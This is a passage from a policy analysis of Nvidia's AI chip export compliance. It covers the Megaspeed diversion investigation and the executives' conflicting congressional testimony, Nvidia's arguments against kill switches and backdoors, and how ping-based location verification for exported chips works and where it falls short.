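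BIS has long told exporters to treat a customer with little or no business background as a warning sign. A new chip-rental company can legitimately have no revenue, since it must buy chips before it can rent them out. Unclear ownership was harder to excuse, because the October 2023 rule was much stricter for buyers with a Chinese parent. Nvidia had to know who owned Megaspeed to know whether it could legally keep selling to it.

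According to Grunewald, New York Times reporters found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald writes that it looks almost as if Megaspeed were Chinese, or as if Alibaba owned the chips. This remark is not a legal finding of Chinese ownership, and lending to a company doesn't normally make the lender its parent.

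Megaspeed's assets rose about ninetyfold in a year to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, and its revenue that year was $294 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, nearly 16 times its 2024 revenue. That ratio gave Nvidia a reason to ask who was paying, but it isn't proof of smuggling, because data-centre companies often borrow heavily before they earn much.

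Nvidia instead made Megaspeed one of its official Cloud Partners, a public sign of approval. Grunewald finds it puzzling that this happened so quickly.

### The inspections of 2025

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in what had become a criminal investigation.

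Nvidia made its own count in late 2025, at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but couldn't find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. Those 50,000 outnumber the 40,000 H200s he thought had legally entered mainland China by early November 2026. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

After visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. In November 2026, Huang said the company had "counted every one". Less than a month later, he told the House committees that he didn't know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Someone else at Nvidia may have done the counting, but Huang shouldn't have vouched for it so firmly if he didn't know the total.

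"Substantially" could also allow for many missing chips. If Nvidia had found 98% of them, more than 2,700 would still be unaccounted for. It is also unclear why Megaspeed would keep so many chips in warehouses, since 50,000 chips at its average price cost about $1.7 billion and a rental company earns nothing from chips in storage. Megaspeed might have been waiting for data-centre space or electricity, which are scarce. Nvidia could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how many chips it found in the warehouses and whether their serial numbers matched its sales records.

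Megaspeed has denied smuggling. It said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with BIS and had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Warren told the Senate that some of Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. Matching serial numbers there to Megaspeed's purchases would be much stronger evidence than a failed count.

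On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods covered by American export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. One of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

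BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, didn't say that diversion had occurred. BIS needs only a reasonable suspicion to list a company, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

### When Nvidia stopped selling

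Nvidia keeps an internal "no-sell" list of companies it won't supply. The government, Teter and Huang have given different accounts of how Megaspeed came to be on it.

| Account | When Nvidia stopped | Reason given | When Huang learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Justice departments | June 2025 | None | Not addressed |
| Teter | October 2025 | Megaspeed refused access to its Malaysian sites | "Right away" |
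| Huang | June 2025 | Megaspeed resisted inspections | "Quite a bit later" |

Huang said in the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Two days earlier he had told the House committees that he didn't know or recall why Nvidia had stopped. He could have refreshed his memory in between, since the government had published the June date in November.

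If Nvidia acted in June, it stopped supplying Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for records, but if it waited until October, it remained free to supply the company for months after federal agents had inspected it. Teter's date is worse for Nvidia, and he says he ordered the block himself, so his account deserves considerable weight. Both dates could be right if Nvidia paused orders in June and made the ban formal in October, which should be possible to check in its order and shipping records.

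Teter also said Nvidia hadn't told the government about the block, according to AsiaOne, so it is unclear where the two departments got their date. Investigators were examining the customer, but they didn't learn about the block from Nvidia.

The two executives contradict each other more directly on what Huang knew. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter testified, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). After the committees released the transcript on 7 December, Senator Ruben Gallego accused Huang of lying. One of the two accounts must be wrong, but it is a lie only if the executive who gave it knew it was false. Messages from 2025 might settle the question, although Huang also testified that he routinely deletes his.

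### Nvidia's questions to the investigators

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had looked into the company and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

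In 2025, Teter learned of a meeting at which Jensen Huang, other Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang. He understood that senior executives wanted him to "find out what's going on", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, then told Kessler, the head of BIS, that Nvidia had a "strange issue". Kessler referred him to the enforcement officials, who said it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

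A supplier can have a legitimate reason to ask officials about a customer, because it needs to know whether to stop selling to them. But Teter also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS. Even if he had learned nothing confidential, he was passing information from the investigating agency to the company it was investigating.

When the committees asked whether Huang had wanted this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Mast said Teter hadn't known about the relationship when he contacted BIS. Teter was voicing a suspicion about someone else's motive, so his answer proves little by itself.

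There is also no public proof that Nvidia's contact weakened the investigation. The Commerce Department paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Civil investigators often step back when prosecutors take over, and a criminal case is normally more serious for the target. Warren said the Commerce Department had reportedly "muzzled" investigators. She has reason to ask questions, since prosecutors had brought no charges against Megaspeed more than a year after the June 2025 inspection.

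### The espionage allegation, and Huang's resignation and return

American officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that intelligence agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, and Trump said in November that the FBI was investigating. China denies the allegation. Reuters couldn't reach her for comment. Jensen Huang told the Senate he didn't believe she was a spy, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets.

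The relationship would be a conflict of interest even if the allegation were false. Whether chips were smuggled also doesn't depend on the allegation, because a company can divert chips for profit without help from an intelligence service.

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive. Huang returned as president, chief executive and director on 23 November, the day BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. Warren said that Trump, whose administration decides Nvidia's export licences, had personally intervened with the board on Huang's behalf.

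The return also complicates Nvidia's internal checks. Teter told the committees that he had "personal feelings" about it, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. As Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter may have to refuse sales that Huang, the chief executive, wants, and he has now contradicted Huang under oath.

### Who was responsible for compliance

Huang repeatedly told the House committees that Teter was responsible for export compliance and vetting customers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter gave a different answer the next day. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, summarised it as "Well, it really wasn't him" and concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers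 say* (2026).

Mast, a Republican, reached a similar conclusion. "They probably had controls like a video game chip-making company," he said, though he praised Teter for knowing the answers to the committee's questions. Nvidia had a compliance team, and Huang called its procedures "strong." The problem Meeks and Mast describe is that no senior executive accepted final responsibility for compliance.

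According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in his interview. Some of those answers concerned details that the head of a huge company could reasonably leave to others. His answers about Megaspeed are harder to excuse that way, because he had attended a meeting about its legal troubles and had publicly vouched for the count of its chips.

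Mast and Moolenaar accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. They meant it as a political criticism, but export law has a similar concept. Under American rules, a seller is treated as knowing that a violation is likely if it is aware of a high probability of one and deliberately avoids finding out. Nvidia could therefore break the law even if no one told it outright that a customer was smuggling, though no authority has found that it did.

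### What Nvidia checked

Huang's main defence is that Nvidia is far removed from the final user. It sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. He told the Senate that chips can be diverted along the way even if Nvidia fully complies with the law. The Super Micro case fits this description, since the alleged scheme involved people at a server maker.

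But Nvidia's own procedures left gaps in the part of the supply chain it could influence. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia doesn't automatically tell server makers when it puts a company on its no-sell list. A blocked customer could then order from a server maker that didn't know it was blocked. Nvidia can see the server makers' customers, so it might still catch the order, but only if someone checks. Teter accepted that Nvidia shouldn't supply a server maker if it knows the chips will go to a cloud company that diverts them.

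The committees also asked how many missing chips would have worried Nvidia. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be located. Fifty chips are a tiny share of a large customer's stock, and a hurried inspector could easily miss them. But they would be worth well over $1 million, and a smuggler who diverted 50 at a time from many customers could move a large number without making Nvidia suspicious.

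Ownership checks matter inside the United States too. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. Chinese ownership doesn't show that a company is smuggling. But sending a chip to an American address is generally not an export, and in those cases no licensing officer reviews the buyer before delivery, so the government depends even more on the seller's own checks.

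When asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today." He argued that Nvidia couldn't be expected to know where its chips were because "these aren't products that have an inherent tracking mechanism in them." He said that Dell doesn't know where its laptops are and that some of Toyota's trucks have ended up with the Islamic State group.

Inspectors have a much better chance of finding a large customer's Nvidia chips than of finding Toyota's vehicles. Toyota sells millions of vehicles to buyers who can drive them anywhere, while a large Nvidia customer keeps thousands of chips in a few buildings with enormous electricity bills. But Nvidia's inspectors still needed Megaspeed's permission to enter. Two days before Teter testified, Nvidia announced that it would introduce location checks for its chips.

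## Nvidia's case against kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia published its fullest argument against building controls into its chips in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20 and sixteen months before it announced those checks. It argued against kill switches and backdoors, while Congress was mainly considering a way to locate exported chips.

### From a House bill to a Chinese summons

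In early May 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, proposed two rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Chipmakers would have to verify that exported chips were where their licences allowed, and a chip without a valid licence would not start up. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act ten days later, which would require location checks. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

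China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, and suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese-made chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature.

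A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The larger danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

The next day, a People's Daily commentator demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Media around the world treated this as the view of the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project found that the commentary appeared on the newspaper's WeChat account but never in print. It judged the piece to be an attempt to intimidate Nvidia rather than a statement from the leadership.

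Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (quoted in Tang (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued at greater length against both backdoors and kill switches in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He had to reassure Chinese customers that no kill switch existed while persuading American politicians not to require one.

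### Four functions that people call backdoors

A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and a backdoor provides hidden access to it. Location reporting only gives an outsider evidence of where the chip is. Under a usage limit, the chip itself blocks certain work, for example because it has left an approved area (geofencing) or has no valid licence.

These functions can overlap. If a chip needs a new licence every month, whoever issues the licences can disable the chip by refusing to renew. A location check could also become a geofence if a software update made the chip stop working whenever the check failed.

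The Chinese regulator called both tracking and remote shutdown backdoors. A Chinese state-media article, translated in Futu News' *How the United States installs backdoors in chips*, did the same with Foster's two proposals and argued that the H20's hardware could support a remote shutdown. That shows at most that Nvidia could have built one. Foster wanted Congress to require a start-up check, which suggests he thought the chips didn't already have one. The claim about tracking had more basis, because independent experts had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

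Reber objected to "kill switches" and to built-in controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent. He didn't discuss location checks for exported chips, so one can accept all of his objections and still support those in the Chip Security Act.

### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, says in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that it doesn't want backdoors, kill switches or spyware either, and that the Act "explicitly forbids" them.

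The clause it quotes is narrower. It bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Officials therefore couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop Nvidia from installing one or Congress from ordering one in another law. It also doesn't mention backdoors, and a hidden way to copy data might not hinder the chip's performance.

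Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report saying that the version of the bill introduced in May 2025 left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches. This is compatible with the clause, since not requiring something now does not rule it out later. Nvidia had some reason to worry about later measures, because Foster had proposed the start-up check alongside tracking.

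### A single point of failure

Reber's main security argument is that attackers will find any built-in control. A chip with a kill switch would accept any shutdown command that carried a valid digital signature. Anyone who obtained the secret signing key, whether by theft, bribery or legal order, could stop every chip that accepted its signatures. Reber contrasts this with "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection keep one failure from bringing down the whole system.

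Engineers could reduce the danger by giving each chip its own key, or by requiring several organisations to sign each command. Someone would still have to guard the keys, and a government that wanted to shut down a large cluster of smuggled chips would need a way to use thousands of keys quickly.

Nvidia already relies on such secrets to sign its software so that computers accept it as genuine. In 2022 hackers stole two of its signing certificates, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. The theft supports Reber's claim that these secrets leak. Customers therefore already face some of this risk without a kill switch, though a kill switch would make a theft much more damaging.

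To show what was at stake, Reber listed products that use Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. Most of these probably don't contain the powerful data-centre chips at issue in the export debate, so a rule limited to those chips wouldn't affect them. An attack on data centres could still do great harm, because hospitals and many other organisations rent computing power there.

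Reber also cited Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that could let a program read data it shouldn't see. Governments and companies worked together to fix them, and he argues that governments shouldn't ask companies to create vulnerabilities. The comparison suits hidden access well, but a location check doesn't by itself let anyone read a customer's data or stop the customer's work.

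An attacker who broke a location check could learn roughly where a chip is or make it appear to be somewhere else. The Action Fund says that a software-based check would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", but it could still have software vulnerabilities, since any program that exchanges messages with an outside server might contain a mistake that lets an attacker in. A small program that only answers location requests would be easier to inspect than one that also monitors the health and inventory of a whole data centre.

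Limits on use vary more in how closely they resemble a kill switch. A remote attacker cannot take control of the H20's speed limit, because Nvidia set it before selling the chip. A licence that the owner must keep renewing online is much closer to a kill switch.

Nvidia has also chosen to limit how buyers use its products. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that roughly halved their speed when they detected software for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because it wanted more of the cards to go to gamers. Nvidia announced the limit publicly, then accidentally released a driver that removed it from one model. The limit didn't expose the cards to hackers, but by 2022 miners had software that got around it.

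### The Clipper chip

The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen to them. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to split a copy between two agencies, which would release both halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Reber calls the project a policy and technical failure that created centralised vulnerabilities and undermined users' confidence.

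He adds that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The best-known flaw mainly helped users evade government surveillance. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the data investigators needed to identify the chip's key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, so a forger would need about 65,000 tries on average to produce a version that passed. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't use the stored keys to decrypt it.

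Blaze's discovery is therefore better evidence that owners may defeat a built-in control than that strangers will take it over. That is a warning for supporters of location checks, because smugglers have a strong motive to forge a chip's location. The fear that someone would steal the stored keys was a separate objection, which applies to any kill switch with central keys.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply, differs from the Clipper chip in three ways. It needs only a software update, it can't read a customer's data, and companies would run it openly instead of the government running it in secret.

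The second difference matters most, because Clipper was meant to give investigators the contents of private calls. The first is less reassuring, since software can contain a backdoor as easily as hardware can. The third understates how open the Clipper project was. The government classified the encryption method but publicly announced the chip and its purpose, and many people rejected it because they knew what it did. Disclosure lets customers make an informed choice, but they may still reject the function.

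### Phone-finding software and the owner's consent

Supporters of controls sometimes compare kill switches to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

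The important difference is that a phone's owner chooses to erase it, while a government or manufacturer would use a kill switch against the owner's wishes. A car dealer who can remotely set the parking brake is a good comparison for a kill switch, but a dealer who could only learn which country the car was in couldn't stop it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Reber's sentence in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the Act would make some form of check compulsory. An optional tool can help an honest company show that it still has its chips, but a smuggler won't install it. A compulsory check could still leave the chip under its owner's control. The owner could run the reporting software and watch what it sends, and if the reports stopped, officials could ask for an inspection instead of shutting the chip down.

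Nvidia first described its own monitoring software in terms that fit Reber's test. A spokesperson called it a "customer-installed software agent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software is no longer optional for those companies. Nvidia can answer that they know about the software and accept it as a condition of doing business, unlike a hidden or remote control. Supporters of the Act can make the same argument for a legal requirement that every buyer knows about in advance.

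### Foreign customers and Beijing's interest

Reber warned that backdoors and kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia has the same concern about tracking, because foreign customers might distrust any function that reports to an American company. Nvidia could then lose sales even if the function is secure.

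The Action Fund expects location checks to reveal little. It estimates that ping-based verification would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, an area roughly the size of Wales. Companies would keep the data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data-centre operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, which could reveal more than a location check about what a customer is doing.

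But a foreign government may also care about what the locations of many chips reveal together. If every chip reported its region, Nvidia could work out how many chips a company had in each country, which would be useful to competitors and intelligence agencies. Even if only Nvidia held the data, a Chinese customer could reasonably doubt that it would refuse requests from the US government, just as supporters of export controls argue that Alibaba can't refuse requests from the Chinese state.

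The American government had also given buyers a reason for suspicion unrelated to Nvidia's designs. In August 2025 Reuters reported that officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*. Customers might distrust a disclosed location check less than a hidden device, but the story made any promise of limited tracking harder to believe.

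Beijing has several reasons to object to tracking besides the fear of espionage. A location check would help Washington find chips that Chinese companies had obtained illegally. Public doubts about the H20 also encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the Ministry of State Security's advice encouraged this more directly. If Nvidia appears to be losing its Chinese customers because of tracking, it also has a stronger argument against tracking in Congress.

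Some of the Chinese concern was probably real. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that when officials advised companies against the H20 that summer, they were firmest about government and national security work. A backdoor would do the most damage there. The American government has kept Huawei's equipment out of sensitive networks for similar reasons without publishing proof of a backdoor.

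The dispute made it awkward for Nvidia to discuss publicly what its chips could do. Telling Congress publicly that it could easily track them would have supported part of the Chinese regulator's accusation. This may help explain why, by Foster's account, Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, on which Nvidia didn't comment. Meanwhile, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, was publicly calling the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

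China's reaction is a poor guide to how customers elsewhere would respond. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even though no American law required tracking and Nvidia had denied that the chip had a backdoor. It also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, while a data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf mainly wants the best chips it can get. Transformer reports a concern that such buyers might turn to Huawei, but in 2026 Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China.

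The Action Fund argues that location checks would increase exports, because Washington could allow more sales to friendly countries if it knew the chips stayed there. That depends on officials loosening other restrictions in return. If they add tracking and keep every existing rule, foreign buyers take on an extra burden without getting easier access to chips.

### What applies to location reporting

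| Function | Attackers could misuse it | The Clipper chip is a precedent | It overrides the owner | Foreign buyers may distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | Yes, perhaps on many chips at once | Partly, because of the central keys | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on use | Mainly if someone can change the limit remotely | Mostly as evidence that owners may defeat a control | Yes, unless the buyer accepted the limit | Yes, especially if the limit can change |
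| Location reporting | To a small extent, through faults in the software | Mostly as evidence that owners may defeat a control | Partly, if it is compulsory | Yes |

Nvidia's arguments are strong against remote disabling and hidden access but much weaker against location reporting alone. A chip that only reports its location has no shutdown command for an attacker to exploit, and investigators can't use it to read anyone's data. The remaining security objection is that the reporting software could contain mistakes, and Reber's own remedies, internal testing and independent validation, would help reduce that risk.

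Distrust among foreign buyers remains a reasonable objection, but nobody has shown how many sales Nvidia would lose because of it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests the company expects most of the affected customers to stay. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) describes the wider programme in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The decision is imperfect evidence, because Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure and its customers had few good alternatives. The tool also covered only a little over 100,000 chips at the time, less than a week of Nvidia's sales.

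Buyers can also reasonably fear that location reporting will lead to remote disabling. Once officials learn that a chip is in the wrong country, they will want a way to stop it, and Foster proposed one from the beginning. Nvidia can already change how its chips behave through software updates, so a location check would add little technical capability, but it could increase the political pressure to use that power. Congress could address this by prohibiting compulsory remote disabling outright, which the clause the Action Fund quotes doesn't do.

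## How a chip's location can be verified

Officials can rely on a location report only if the chip's owner can't easily fake it, so having the chip report its own position isn't enough. Ping-based verification instead relies on the speed of light, because a chip that answers a server very quickly can't be far from it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives an early detailed account of the method. It adapts techniques that computer scientists developed mostly to check whether cloud companies kept data in the promised country.

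### From a reply to a distance

A single check has five steps:

1. A server at a known position sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware. Each chip has its own key.
3. The signed reply travels back, and the server stops timing.
4. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

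The number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer is useless. The server also uses its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by resetting the chip's. The formula is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. This works even if the two trips take different routes, because together they must cover at least twice the straight-line distance.

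Light travels through fibre-optic cable at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the server. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 750 km. The 750 km limit is safer because radio and satellite signals travel faster than light in fibre.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so even at the higher speed a signal would need over 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, but it could be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore, and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is across a narrow strait.

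A second server narrows the area. If the chip also answered a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it would be at most 150 km from that city and so couldn't be in Singapore. With more servers, the chip has to be in the area where all of their circles overlap. An official who only wants to know whether the chip has gone to China may need just the first server.

The check is harder when the forbidden place is closer to the server. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to respond to a server in each city to rule out that it is in a place considered forbidden by IAPS or in the example above.

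| Server | Place to rule out | Distance (km) | Time limit at vacuum speed (milliseconds) | Time limit at fibre speed (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Mainland China | over 2,000 | 13 | 20 |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 | 4 | 6 |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 | 0.7 | 1 |

### Why an honest chip can seem far away

A chip near a server can still respond slowly because the network is busy, the chip takes time to sign its response, or the traffic takes an indirect route. Each extra millisecond raises the upper limit on the chip's distance from the server by 100 km at fibre speed and 150 km at vacuum speed. In one IAPS example of an indirect route, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart.

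Some connections are much slower for the distance they cover. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow could come from a chip anywhere.

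Officials therefore have to choose between certainty and convenience. If they calculate the limit using the speed of light in a vacuum, no chip outside it can pass, but many chips within it will fail. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS thought more than half of those might fail.

An unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would reduce these failures through calibration. The servers first ping one another. Engineers already know the distances between the servers, so they can plot delay against distance and draw a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay. Calibration makes the circles much smaller, but the limit becomes statistical instead of physical, because about 5% of the measured server pairs were farther apart than the curve allows.

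To limit such errors, the proposal has each server ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, which congestion has slowed least. The system flags a chip only if the readings stay suspicious for hours or days. The proposal cites studies that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. These results make the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of 50 miles plausible where many servers are nearby, though the studies located ordinary computers, not AI chips.

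### What a reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that the chip was within a certain distance of the server at that moment, because an owner can't shorten the time a signal needs to travel. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner can add delay. For this reason, Alpay and Alpay (2026) call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. A slow reply from a chip that should be in Singapore doesn't rule out China, so it gives officials a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove smuggling.

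A chip that is switched off, packed in a crate or disconnected from the internet can't reply to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings therefore can't detect diversion between export and installation. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit.

A central list of chips and their declared locations would help officials notice diverted chips. If smugglers diverted a chip on its way to a data centre, it would never check in from there, and officials could ask about it after a few weeks. Without the list, nobody would notice that it was missing. A missing reply could also have an innocent explanation, since some customers keep their data centres off the internet for security. The Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these customers.

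A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfect location check would not have reduced the computing power that Chinese companies legally rented abroad.

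The same article argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. But ping checks don't have to be continuous, and the messages are short. Checking a million chips once a day, with 20 pings to each chip from each of five servers, would take fewer than 1,200 pings a second across the whole network. Finding people to follow up the results would be harder. If 1% of those chips kept giving odd readings, officials would have 10,000 to investigate, although many would probably be in the same few data centres and share a poor connection.

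### What the guarantee depends on

The method works only if each chip's key stays secret, because the signature ties a reply to a particular chip. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said Nvidia's public documents indicate that the key is on the processor itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would require highly specialised tools, but a government might have them.

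The servers must also be trustworthy. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a way of combining their results that stays accurate even if some servers are unreliable. There must also be enough servers close to the chips, especially near the borders of restricted countries.

GeoComply and the American Security Fund (2026), in a paper supporting the Chip Security Act, argue that the laws of physics prevent anyone from making a chip look closer to a server than it is. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The claim is correct for a maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, provided that the key and servers are secure. It is less certain for calibrated estimates, which assume that the chip's connection is about as slow as ordinary internet traffic. IAPS thinks a capable opponent could use a faster connection.

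IAPS expects the check to deter companies that fear being caught, including shell companies willing to spend heavily on deception. It doesn't expect the check to stop a government that doesn't mind being caught, though it thinks the check would raise that government's costs and occasionally expose it. Most known smuggling cases involve middlemen who need to keep buying from American suppliers, so a check that works most of the time could be a real threat to them.

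### Tests on real chips

Transformer reports that engineers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. They used the chip's existing ability to prove its identity, and timed its replies with servers rented through Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. The demonstration succeeded, which is good evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed, signed exchange. Transformer gives no distances or error rates, so the test is weak evidence about how accurately a worldwide system could locate a chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary".

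In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay published measurements from rented machines. They mostly used RIPE Atlas, an international network of small measuring devices at registered positions. For each machine, they tested the claimed location and 11 false ones in other parts of the world to see which locations the network delays could rule out.

| Machine tested | Measuring points that got a reply | Tightest distance limit (km) | Measured position | False locations rejected |
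|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 | Right continent only | 9 of 11 |
| Machine with a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 | 167 | 298 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
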